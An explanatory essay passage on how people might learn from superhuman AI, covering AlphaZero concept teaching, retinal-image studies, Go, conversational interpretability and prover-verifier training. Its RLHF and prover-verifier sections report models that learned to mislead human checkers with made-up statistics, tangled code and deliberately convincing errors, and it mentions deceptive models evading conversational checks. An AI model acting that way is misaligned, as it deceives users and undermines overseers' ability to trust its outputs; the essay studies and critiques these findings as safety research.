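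A real layer can have thousands of activations, and many different vectors would separate one pair of lines. Schut and colleagues narrow the choice by adding rejected lines that branch off from the chosen one after one move, two moves and so on. Each rejected line adds inequalities, which makes it less likely that v captures an accident or a mixture of ideas. For plans that work by preventing something, they reverse the inequality. They ignore pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated almost equally, because it may have chosen between them arbitrarily.

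The researchers chose to search layers 19 and 23. To decide, they ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network and counted the independent directions in which the activations varied. Layer 19 had 8,269 directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the grandmasters'. Layer 23, which helps select the move, had 6,771 and 6,544. The boards varied no more in AlphaZero's games (728 directions) than in the grandmasters' (730), so the extra variety arises inside the network.

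*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) also suggests, for another chess network, that deeper layers are less like human thinking. The researchers could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in early layers, but with only 50–65% in deeper ones. The deeper layers may contain new ideas, or they may hold familiar information in a form that is better suited to choosing a move and harder for researchers to read.

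### Two filters

Most of the vectors this search produces are useless for teaching, because they represent ideas that players already know or fit only the position they came from. To test a vector, Schut and colleagues first look for other positions where it also scores AlphaZero's chosen line above a rejected one at every step. Each of these positions, which they call *prototypes*, can serve as a puzzle with AlphaZero's move as the solution.

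The *teachability* filter tests whether a weaker network can learn from the prototypes. The student is a version of AlphaZero saved earlier in training. It plays chess reasonably well but chooses the same move as the final version on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. The researchers train it on some of the prototypes until the probabilities it assigns to moves resemble the final version's, then test it on others. For comparison, they train an identical student on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

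This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. The paper attributes this to the 20% rule for choosing a student, so it is unclear how many of them were removed because a student trained on them without improving.

Students learned the surviving concepts efficiently. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, a student played new prototypes as well as AlphaZero did after 10,000 to 250,000 further rounds of self-play training. But these students also improved on random positions, by more than students trained on random positions did, so some of what they learned was general chess skill rather than the concept.

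The *novelty* filter asks whether the concept is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of people's. The researchers extract the main directions of variation in the activations from each set of games, then try to rebuild v from a limited number, k, of these directions:

novelty = (error using k directions from human games) − (error using k directions from AlphaZero's games)

A positive result means that the vector can be reconstructed more accurately from AlphaZero's games. Schut and colleagues kept a vector only if the result was positive for every k they tried. This removed 27.1% of the vectors that had passed the first filter, teachability. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the teachability filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

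Grandmasters may know an idea that is rare in their games. They may consider it too risky, or their opponents may seldom allow it. The filter also uses AlphaZero's network to measure human games, but that network learned from AlphaZero's games and may represent them in more detail than human games. A better test of novelty is whether strong players can already solve the puzzles.

### The test on four grandmasters

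The four participants were all current or former world champions. Each received a different set of three or four concepts, 13 in total, with four puzzles per concept in each round. The study had three phases:

1. The grandmaster tried to solve the puzzles without help.
2. The grandmaster studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's continuations.
3. The grandmaster tried new puzzles drawn from the same concepts.

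Chance decided which puzzles came before the teaching and which came after. The grandmasters never saw a name or description of any concept.

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

(The published table gives the last score as 7 out of 15, but the gain of 6 percentage points printed beside it fits 7 out of 16, as does the 44% in Schut and colleagues' 2023 version.)

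All four grandmasters improved, but the percentages are based on very few puzzles. Together they solved 13 of 52 before the teaching and 24 of 52 afterwards. The first grandmaster, who had solved none before, accounted for five of the 11 extra solutions, while the fourth solved only one more. The 13 puzzles solved at the start suggest that some of the ideas were not entirely new to these players.

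Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small. Even if the 13 results were as close together as this split allows, it would be about 0.32, making the gain less than three times its standard error rather than about seven times. This is still some evidence of improvement, but if rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 11% of the time.

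A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. This is a sensible standard because AlphaZero is much stronger than any person. However, a different but equally good move would have counted as wrong, and AlphaZero's move would have counted as correct even if the grandmaster played it for an unrelated reason.

More seriously, the study reports no comparison group of players who were not taught the concepts. After seeing a dozen surprising solutions, a player might simply start looking for surprising moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but argue that players at this level already search for non-obvious ideas. In their own experiment with networks, however, student networks taught one concept also got better at random positions, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously. That experiment included a suitable control, a student trained on random positions.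 The equivalent for people would be a second group of grandmasters who studied the same number of AlphaZero's solutions, chosen without regard to concept.

The test also used only positions in which the concept applied. In a real game, players must judge for themselves when to sacrifice a queen, and a player who has learned to try it too often could lose more games than before. Adding similar positions where the ordinary move is best would show whether the grandmasters had learned when to use the concept. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions require a larger one.

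### A skill without a description

One grandmaster seems to have learned the concept behind the bishop move to g5 that provokes Black's pawn to h6 and prepares a queen sacrifice. The grandmaster solved none of the concept's four puzzles before the teaching and two of four afterwards. In another puzzle for this concept, White makes a quiet queen move to d2. In one continuation, White later sacrifices a pawn by pushing it to b4, even though White's own king is on b1. The push opens the position when Black is badly placed to respond.

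After seeing AlphaZero's analysis, the grandmaster could explain the queen's move to d2. The queen stops a black knight from reaching e4, protects f4, and is well placed if White pushes the b-pawn later. This explains the move well, but not what it has in common with the other puzzle, where a bishop provokes a pawn on the other side of the board. Schut and colleagues suggest that both plans use tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve longer-term and preventive aims. That description would fit many good chess games, and they admit that the exact connection between the two puzzles is not immediately clear.

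They also measured how the concept relates to concepts that already have names. It was linked to White gaining space, meaning control of more of the board, and to recapturing material. Both links fit the puzzles, but a player told to gain space and recapture material would not find the queen move from that advice.

Schut and colleagues' 2023 version also describes a concept that people did not learn, which involves having more space but less material. It is much easier to put into words, and strong players already know that space can make up for lost material. The hard part is judging when it does, and a short phrase can't convey that any more than four puzzles did. The authors suspect that people struggle because they have fixed expectations about which ideas matter in which positions and give more weight to material than AlphaZero does.

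Teaching by example can therefore give a player a skill that neither the player nor the teacher can describe. This may be enough for a competitor. Such a skill also fits Schut and colleagues' definition of a concept, which doesn't require the learner to put it into words. They left out written explanations partly because these can go wrong, and a puzzle with a solution at least contains no description of AlphaZero's reasons that could be false.

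One disadvantage is that the grandmaster could pass the idea on only by showing the same puzzles to another player, who would also have to be strong enough to learn from them. Another is that no one could criticise it. Players can look for exceptions to a stated rule, such as that a queen sacrifice works when the opposing king has a weakened pawn in front of it, but not to a feeling that the sacrifice is right.

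Good descriptions can also save a lot of training time. The standard example is sorting day-old chicks by sex, which took professionals years of practice to do well. Biederman and Shiffrar identified a simple visual difference and explained it to beginners, who were soon about as accurate as the professionals. Most of the difficulty was in finding the feature rather than learning to use it.

### Signs of sex in retinal photographs

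A medical study applied the lesson of chick sexing to something that only a model could detect. Ophthalmologists cannot tell from an ordinary photograph of a healthy retina whether the patient is male or female, but neural networks can. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) tried to find out what the networks detect and teach it to people. The skill has little clinical value because the patient's sex is already in the medical record, but the record let the researchers check answers without relying on the model. The chess study had no independent way to check answers.

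The researchers trained a network on a few thousand photographs and then looked for clues to how it classified them. One technique highlighted the parts of each image that most affected the result, mainly the blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Another altered photographs to make the network classify them more strongly as male or female. The "male" versions gained thick tubes resembling blood vessels and a more sharply defined disc. The researchers used these pictures to write down 14 measurable hypotheses, for example that the vessels have more branches in male eyes, rather than treating the pictures as explanations.

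They tested all 14 hypotheses on 100 new photographs, and nine held up. They then tested those nine on another 400 photographs, and five held up again. The vessels in male eyes were longer, had more branches and more branching points, and covered more of the upper outer quarter of the retina. The area around the optic disc was also darker.

In the first test, the optic disc was clearly larger in male eyes, by 0.71 standard deviations, but in the second the difference was only 0.12 and not statistically significant. The difference in the number of branches was still present in the second test but fell from 1.07 standard deviations to 0.27. If the researchers had stopped after the first test, they would have taught people several signs that were weak or absent.

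Next, 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal images looked at 100 pairs of photographs and picked the male eye in each pair. They then trained for about 15 minutes with a short illustrated presentation on the signs and 50 practice pairs with feedback. Finally, they judged 100 pairs again without feedback.

| Group | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 65.9% |
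| People without experience | 52.0% | 66.2% |

Both groups started near chance and improved by the same amount, so years of examining retinas gave the ophthalmologists no advantage, which is consistent with the chick example.

The improvement is large compared with the variation between participants, but it isn't clear which part of the training produced it, because everyone received both the descriptions and the practice. A rough calculation suggests that the descriptions were not the whole cause. If the measurements follow a bell curve, someone who used only the strongest of the five signs, and measured it perfectly, would pick the male eye about 58% of the time. Combining all five would give about 65% if they were independent, but four of them describe the same blood vessels. The participants did slightly better than 65% by eye. They may have learned something from the practice pairs that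 nobody had put into words, or the test may have used photographs with unusually clear differences.

The network's accuracy can be compared directly with the participants' because both were measured on the same task. The network's measure, the area under the curve, is the probability that it would rank a random male eye as more male than a random female eye. It scored 0.66 on one collection of photographs and 0.73 on another. Delavari and colleagues consider the participants' similar scores consistent with people having learned everything the network could teach them. But the people and the network could have reached similar scores using different signs, and the study did not compare which pairs each got wrong.

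A much better network, which Poplin and colleagues trained on nearly 1.8 million images, scored 0.97. People at 66% are only about a third of the way from guessing to that level, so most of what the best network detects is still unexplained.

*AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025) trained networks to predict sex from the retinas of people with diabetic eye disease, to study whether the disease looks different in men and women. Ipek Oruç, who led the 2023 research, hopes that other teams will use its method to find unseen signs of various conditions, according to *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* (2024), an article from the Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute. Delavari and colleagues say that the method has yet to be shown to be clinically useful, so the obvious next step is to test it on a disease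 that doctors currently miss.

### How Go changed after AlphaGo

Go offers evidence on a far larger scale, because a whole profession has studied with superhuman programs since AlphaGo's victory in 2016. Shin and colleagues (2023) and other researchers have linked exposure to AI with better moves and more novel ones. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues mention these findings in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026), along with evidence that players have converged on fewer patterns. They study whether professionals now play more complicated positions.

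They measure complication with a quantity they call *tension*. The Go program KataGo predicts which player will end up controlling each part of the board. The researchers add a stone at a random point, record how the predictions change, and repeat this many times. Two groups of stones are linked if their prospects tend to change together, and the link is stronger if the groups are close to each other. Contested areas of empty board can be linked to groups in the same way. Tension is the largest eigenvalue of the table of link strengths, which grows when many parts of the board depend on one another.

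For example, if six groups form three separate pairs, and the link within each pair has strength w, the tension is w. If all six are linked to each other with the same strength, the tension is 5w. A player can deal with the separate pairs one at a time, but when all six groups are linked, any move may affect all of them.

Cerioli and colleagues applied this measure to professional games from 1980 to 2026. Tension was fairly stable until 2007, began to rise after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then settled at a higher level than before. Since 2016, professionals have played with more tension than in 2000–2015, but slightly less than the program Leela Zero.

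Random moves produce more tension than professional play does, and beginners' games have more than masters' games, so high tension is not good in itself. To separate these cases, the researchers also look at the distance between successive moves and the number of captures, which place modern professionals close to the strongest programs and away from beginners. Human error rates still rise through the later middlegame as fights accumulate, while the programs' rates seem to stay low. Apparently, professionals have found it easier to learn to enter complicated positions than to learn to handle them.

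The rise began about eight years before AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, so AlphaGo is unlikely to explain all of it. Cerioli and colleagues point out that earlier Go programs such as Crazy Stone were improving at that time. These programs may have influenced professionals, but so may changes in training, time limits or who was playing.

Even if AI caused the whole change, the trend would not show that anyone had explained anything. Since 2016 professionals have been able to look up a program's preferred move in any position, memorise its opening sequences, practise against it, and read human commentary on its games. A player who copies a new corner sequence without understanding it will produce the same game record as one who knows why it works. Comparing players who gained access to the programs at different times would help establish that AI was the cause, but it would not separate the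 effects of these ways of learning.

A Go program typically shows a professional a move, an evaluation and a likely continuation, which is close to what the grandmasters saw in the second phase of the AlphaZero study. The main difference is that nobody has sorted the Go examples by concept. If professionals have learned new ideas from them anyway, sorting may matter less than is assumed in the chess study. Neither the Go records nor the chess study can settle this, because neither compares sorted examples with unsorted ones.

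## Explanation by conversation, and what the explaining model is trained for

A grandmaster who studied AlphaZero's puzzles could not ask the program what the puzzles had in common. A language model can answer questions, and it can ask its own to find out what a reader has not understood. How much this helps depends on whether the model can describe the idea correctly and on what its developers rewarded during training. A model rewarded for explanations that people like can learn to write them whether or not they are true.

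### A lesson that adapts to the learner

In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose using conversation to understand AI models. In *agentic interpretability*, the model talks with a user over many turns and takes the initiative in explaining. It builds up an estimate of what the user knows, and the user comes to understand the model better. The researchers contrast this with *inspective* interpretability, in which people examine the network's internal parts.

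The model's estimate of what the user knows can be informal. If a user has said that gravitational waves are new to them, a language model with that message still in its input can avoid relying on the term. A more elaborate system might keep a chart of what the user has understood and what still confuses them. Kim and colleagues argue that without any such information, the model has to guess what the user needs, and will succeed only by luck or by writing far too much.

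They also rely on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea of the *zone of proximal development*, which contains the tasks that a learner can't yet do alone but can do with help. According to Vygotsky, people learn most from these tasks, so a good teacher has to find out where the zone begins and ends.

As an example, Kim and colleagues imagine a version of AlphaZero built on a language model, which teaches a player a new concept called "super_chess_37". They only sketch the idea. With the queen sacrifice from Schut and colleagues' study as the concept, a lesson might run like this:

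1. The model sets three puzzles. The player quickly finds a queen sacrifice that forces mate. With a hint to look at Black's king, the player also finds one that gains only a lasting attack. The player can't solve the third even with hints, because White must first use a bishop to provoke Black's pawn to h6.
2. The model starts with sacrifices for a lasting attack, since the player can solve these with help. It gives fewer hints each time.
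3. The model returns to the third puzzle and shows the position with Black's pawn on h6 and then on h7. It asks in which version the sacrifice works.
4. The player gives the right answer but thinks the reason is a badly placed knight. The model moves the knight to a better square and shows that the sacrifice still works.
5. The model introduces the name "super_chess_37" and sets new positions, including some where the concept does not apply. The player predicts which are which.

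The last step is also a test, and Kim and colleagues suggest measuring a learner's understanding by the accuracy of such predictions. Unlike the test in the AlphaZero study, this one includes positions where the concept does not apply.

This lesson also puts the concept into words, which the AlphaZero study avoided, and the words could be wrong. Kim and colleagues accept that models do not know why they behave as they do, and compare them to native speakers, who speak fluently but struggle to teach grammar rules. They suggest that the user and the model work out the rule together, with the user asking what the model would do in slightly different cases.

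This makes good sense in chess, because a user can confirm what AlphaZero plays on a changed board by running it, but can't so easily confirm the language model's account of why. The comparison between h6 and h7 would teach the player something even if the model's commentary were nonsense.

### A new word for a machine's concept

A name like "super_chess_37" sounds awkward, but a familiar name could mislead. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) gives the example of the "sentiment neuron", a single activation that OpenAI researchers found in a network in 2017. It correlated reasonably well with whether a text was positive or negative. Calling it "sentiment" suggests that it matches the human idea, while a new word would remind researchers to look for differences.

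Hewitt and colleagues defend new words against the objection that existing ones are enough because a long description can express any concept. They reply that people can't easily build on a long description, whereas English speakers can form "houseboat" and "courthouse" because they have the word "house". They accept that someone can have a name for a concept without understanding it.

*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) tests a way to create such words. A language model converts each word it reads into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. The researchers add a new word, give it a copy of an unrelated existing word's embedding, and then adjust only that copy. The model therefore behaves exactly as before on any prompt that does not contain the new word.

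Each training example has a question followed by "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the blank. It also has a chosen response that shows the concept and a rejected response that does not. For any response y, let r(y) = log(p(y)/p₀(y)), where p₀ is the response's probability before training and p is its probability now. Training reduces this quantity:

−log σ(β[r(chosen) − r(rejected)]) − log σ(β r(chosen))

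The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets the scale. At the start both values of r are zero, so the total is 2 log 2, or about 1.39. It falls towards zero as the chosen response becomes more likely, both in itself and compared with the rejected one. (The paper prints a plus sign where the standard method has a minus. The formula here follows the standard method.)

The researchers trained words for seven simple concepts in Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, with 2,100 examples for each. They then asked Gemma what the words meant. In one version Gemma listed synonyms, and in another it answered twelve open questions about the word, which a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condensed into a description.

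Hewitt and colleagues checked these answers by replacing the new word in the prompt with the synonym or the description and measuring whether Gemma behaved the same way, a method they call *plug-in evaluation*. In their results, 0% is Gemma's normal behaviour and 100% is behaviour that matches the training examples.

| Intended meaning | New word | Description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 36% | 39% | 24% |
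| Short answer | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answer | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The new words worked well, except the one for long answers. It increased Gemma's answers from their normal length of about 780 words to only about 1,040, while the training examples had about 1,500.

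The descriptions look nearly as good, but the one with the highest score shows a weakness in the test. It was the description for wrong answers, and it was an instruction for Gemma to reply with a random word or string of characters, or to refuse to engage. Following it produces wrong answers, but it would give a reader an odd idea of a concept that just meant "incorrect". Plug-in evaluation shows that a description causes the right behaviour, but very different descriptions can cause the same behaviour.

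It is also unclear how far these were Gemma's own descriptions. The questions contained the new word, so they could trigger the behaviour they were about. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemma used "like" more often when answering questions about the "like" word, and that Gemini responded to this rather than to anything Gemma wrote about the word's meaning.

Some of Gemma's synonyms had meanings for models that they don't have for people. One of its synonyms for the new word for single-sentence answers was "lack". When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length of Gemma's responses fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had not been exposed to the new word, from 37 sentences to 4. Few people would have guessed this meaning of "lack", so it is a small example of people learning about models by asking one.

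But most of the seven concepts were human ones. Another experiment came closer to a machine's concept, using a new word for answers to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer. A user could hardly write instructions for producing such answers. Gemma succeeded 67% of the time with the new word and 28% with five examples in the prompt instead. For short answers, which people can easily describe, it did better with examples (92%) than with a new word (74%).

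In their earlier position paper, Hewitt and colleagues also trained a word for Gemma's own idea of a good response, using the responses that Gemma had rated highest and lowest. When they used this word to ask for "extremely good" responses, Gemma rated the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good" responses. Gemma had never seen the word with "not" in training, so the word seems to combine with ordinary language. But the request for a bad tiramisu recipe produced a refusal, and Gemma often rated refusals lowest, so refusals may explain part of the gap.

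None of these experiments tested whether people understood a model better after talking to it about a new word. The conversation was one-sided, because Gemma could read the new words but not write them. Someone also has to collect examples of a concept before training a word for it, which for "super_chess_37" would mean doing much of the AlphaZero study first. Hewitt and colleagues say that new words do not solve the problem of making explanations faithful to the model.

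### What a conversation can miss

Conversation is a poor way to investigate an uncooperative or deceptive model. Kim and colleagues concede this and recommend inspective methods for high-stakes work, such as looking for hidden goals. They argue that people should learn what they can through conversation while most models still cooperate.

They also propose combining the two approaches in "open-model surgery". Researchers would talk to a model while changing its internal parts, for example by amplifying some activations, and ask it to explain the effect. A deceptive model would have to keep its story consistent with evidence the researchers could see for themselves. This might expose a contradiction, but that would not prove deception, since an honest model can also be wrong about its own workings.

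Conversations are also incomplete. A user learns only about the topics that come up, which may not include rare but important behaviour. Kim and colleagues accept this in exchange for an explanation that suits one person. They agree that examining a network directly is probably more efficient for someone who wants to find every part of it involved in some behaviour.

Another objection is that a conversation leaves no shared record. A highlighted image or a list of rules looks the same to everyone, so people can criticise it together. Two users who ask about the same model, however, will have different conversations. Kim and colleagues suggest asking the model for a report at the end, like the minutes of a meeting, and correcting it together. This would help, but language models often overstate results in summaries, so the full transcript should be available beneath the report. Because conversations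 differ, this kind of explanation is also hard to evaluate.

Kim and colleagues also mention the risk that a model's picture of its user may change its behaviour in subtle and unwanted ways. A language model's training determines whether it uses knowledge of what a user misunderstands to correct the misunderstanding, as a teacher can, or to persuade the user, as a salesperson can to close a sale.

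### What happens when approval is the reward

Developers commonly train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate a model's responses, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict the ratings, and the developers then train the first model to get high predicted ratings. Raters may approve of an answer because it is correct or because it looks correct, and the reward is the same in both cases.

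Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how this affects the people who check the answers. In one task, a model read a story of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, who could consult the story, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a short program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge whether it was correct, and could run it on their own test cases.

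The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models. One learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' responses. For programming, they rewarded code that passed the two easiest tests for each problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

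| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed, so nearly all of the extra approval was undeserved. The evaluators had not become careless, since they used the full three minutes on questions before and after the training and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

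Wen and colleagues also examined how the models' output persuaded people. The trained question-answering model produced made-up statistics and quotations that sounded relevant. Its arguments consistently supported one answer, while the original model's sometimes shifted to another answer halfway through. The trained programming model produced tangled, hard-to-read code that passed simple tests. One evaluator was completely confident in a program that passed all four of the evaluator's tests but failed about 73% of the full set.

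The training behind these results had serious flaws. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models were given the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story, so they could not reward an answer for being correct. The model being trained was given only the first part of the story, cut to fewer than 500 tokens. GPT-4o judged that this left too little information to answer 86–88% of the questions. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model ended up giving the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

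They then gave the full story to both the reward model and the model in training, using the general-preference reward. They also switched to a newer model that could take in the whole text, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment it had stayed near 50%, which is what guessing would give. With these changes, the model earned more reward by becoming more accurate.

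Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, and they corrected only one of the three experiments. In the programming experiment, they found a milder version of the problem, with 30–35% of the prompts cut short. When they tried the newer model with the shortened stories, its accuracy stayed close to guessing, but they no longer saw reward rise while accuracy fell, their definition of reward hacking. Wen and colleagues' main finding was that approval rose while accuracy stayed flat, so this comparison undermines it less than the full correction does.

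According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers defended the missing information as realistic because people who judge a model's answers often lack the full text too. But the original paper does not mention the missing information, and a developer would normally try to avoid this problem. The study is therefore poor evidence about how often ordinary RLHF produces misleading models. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute the general risk, and say that training on users' feedback has already led to misleading behaviour in released products.

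The human results still show that a model rewarded by a judge who couldn't check its claims learned to make arguments that also fooled people who could check them. Anyone who rates explanations of superhuman outputs may be in that judge's position. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a superhuman model may have the right answer, while the model in this experiment usually had no way to find it.

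When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for correctness instead of approval, the models became more accurate and misled people far less. But the question-answering model's explanations were generally unconvincing, because its training had not rewarded it for explaining well, and evaluators often chose "I'm not sure".

### Training a strong model against a weaker checker

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, found the same problem in grade-school mathematics. They rewarded a model from the GPT-4 family only for correct final answers. It became much more accurate but began solving each problem in several ways at once, and its solutions later became largely unintelligible. The researchers gave people 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct. The participants made nearly twice as many errors on the highly trained model's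 solutions as on less optimised ones, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

The researchers' answer was a game between a strong model, the *prover*, and a weaker one, the *verifier*. The verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. The aim was a prover whose correct solutions the verifier accepts, a property called *completeness*, and a verifier that no similar prover can fool with an incorrect solution, which is called *soundness*. Each round of training has four steps:

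1. The researchers collect correct and incorrect solutions from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. They train the verifier to score the correct solutions above the incorrect ones.
3. They train a new prover, with a prompt that assigns it one of two roles at random. The "helpful" prover earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. The "sneaky" prover earns one for incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly.
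4. They add the new prover's solutions to the verifier's training data and begin again, with both models reset to their starting weights.

A solution's exact reward depends on how its verifier score compares with the scores of other solutions to the same problem. Suppose the verifier gives four solutions scores of 3, 2, 0 and −1, with an average of 1. The two below average each earn −1, whether or not their answers are correct. The other two are 2 points and 1 point above average. If the first is correct and the second is not, the helpful prover earns 2 for the first and −1 for the second, and the sneaky prover earns −2 and 1.

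This rule puts a lot of weight on being convincing. The helpful prover earns −1 for a correct solution that the verifier finds less convincing than average, but loses only half a point for an incorrect one that scores half a point above average. Kirchner and colleagues chose this rule because a stricter one, which always penalised wrong answers, worked worse in training. They suspect that the stricter rule quickly led the two provers to develop different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart by style without learning to spot mistakes.

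The sneaky prover's errors became harder to see. In one of OpenAI's examples, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so the father is 45. In round 1, the sneaky prover wrote that 5 × 9 is 36. By round 3, its arithmetic was right, but it made Shawna five times as old as Aliya, which gave 75 for the father. A reader has to go back to the question to notice that error.

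The verifier also became harder to fool. Over the rounds, human checkers became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, they judged them about as well as solutions from the original model, which was much less accurate at mathematics. This is encouraging because no person had rated the solutions during training. But the game also trains a sneaky prover to write convincing errors, and people did worse against it as the rounds went on, although that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

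Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier, without requiring a correct answer. The verifier became somewhat harder to fool, but people were no better at judging the solutions. This pilot was similarly flawed, but its results are consistent with the concern about training on approval.

Legible solutions were less accurate, a loss the researchers call a *legibility tax*. OpenAI reports that the game improved accuracy about half as much as rewarding correctness alone did. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the final accuracies at 60% for the game and 80% for rewarding correctness alone.

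The verifier's size mattered too. Training was unstable with a verifier that had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, and the prover's solutions were weak and hard to read. When the verifier was as large as the prover, accuracy was high but the solutions were again hard to read. A verifier helps human readers only if it fails on some of the things they find hard. Lean is an extreme case of one that does not, since it accepts any correct formal proof, however unreadable.

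It is uncertain how well this would work for superhuman outputs, because everyone in the study could have solved the problems with more time and the training relied on known answers. Kirchner and colleagues also distinguish legibility from an account of the model's reasoning. A legible solution lets people check whether the answer is right, however the model found it, so the game is a way to explain the result and not the process.

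### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that their setup had made the loss of accuracy from legibility training larger than necessary. Their prover had to find the answer and explain it in the same text, so training it to write clearly also limited how it could solve the problem. They suggested letting one model solve the problem in whatever way works best and training a second to turn its work into a readable solution.

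Kim and Lee built a version of this in which they trained a *solver* for correctness alone, then a *translator* to rewrite its solutions so that a weaker verifier could check them. A sneaky translator's task was to make wrong answers convincing, as in the original game. They used an older and smaller model, Llama-2-7b, and tested it on 1,024 grade-school problems.

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
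| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator gave the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the tax almost disappeared. However, the comparison with the ordinary game may unfairly favor the translator setup, because the solver could reason at length before the translator began, while the model in the ordinary game had no separate space to think. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could account for much of the difference.

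They did not test the solutions on people. They observed that the translations became shorter and more structured over the rounds, but a short, structured solution can still be misleading. They also call a translation "faithful" whenever it ends with the solver's answer, even if the translator invented an entirely new argument instead of following the solver's reasoning.

The solver got 43% of the problems wrong, and the translator had to write up those answers too. Kim and Lee's reward is meant to discourage the translator from making wrong answers convincing. But a translation that the verifier scores below average always loses 2 points. If the answer is wrong, a translation scored above average loses points equal to its standardised score, which can't exceed about 1.7 with four attempts per problem. The translator therefore loses the fewest points by making a wrong answer slightly more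 convincing than average, and the reward gives it little incentive to make the answer look doubtful.

A model that explains superhuman outputs would need a better incentive. For example, training could reward it for marking the steps it could not justify, so that readers know which ones to check.

### Using questions to check a claim

In all these games the verifier reads a finished solution. Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting it question the prover over several rounds, which would bring the method closer to a conversation. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) applies the computer science theory of interactive proofs to such exchanges between people and language models. In an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions a powerful prover before deciding whether to accept its claim. The theory's usual guarantees depend on both sides being reliable, but a person may misjudge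 a check, and an honest model may answer a fair question badly.

Suppose a reader asks four questions about each claim and accepts it only if all four answers are satisfactory. If a false claim has a 30% chance of surviving each question, and the questions are independent, the reader will accept fewer than 1% of false claims. But if an honest model gives a poor answer to one good question in ten, the reader will also reject about 34% of its true claims.

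The questions may not be independent, either. A reader who has misunderstood a definition may misjudge all four answers because of it, and the fourth question then adds almost no protection. The risk is greater in agentic interpretability, where the model chooses the next step and could lead the reader towards questions it can answer well. That may suit a student, but a reader who wants to check the model's claims should choose at least some of the questions.

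## Displays of a model's internal computation

A reader who doubts a model's account of its own workings can examine the computation instead. Raw activations have no labels, so researchers have developed attribution graphs, which diagram the steps behind one output token, and have trained models to describe activations in words.

### Building an attribution graph

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced Anthropic's version of the method. In one example, a small 18-layer language model correctly continues the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG".

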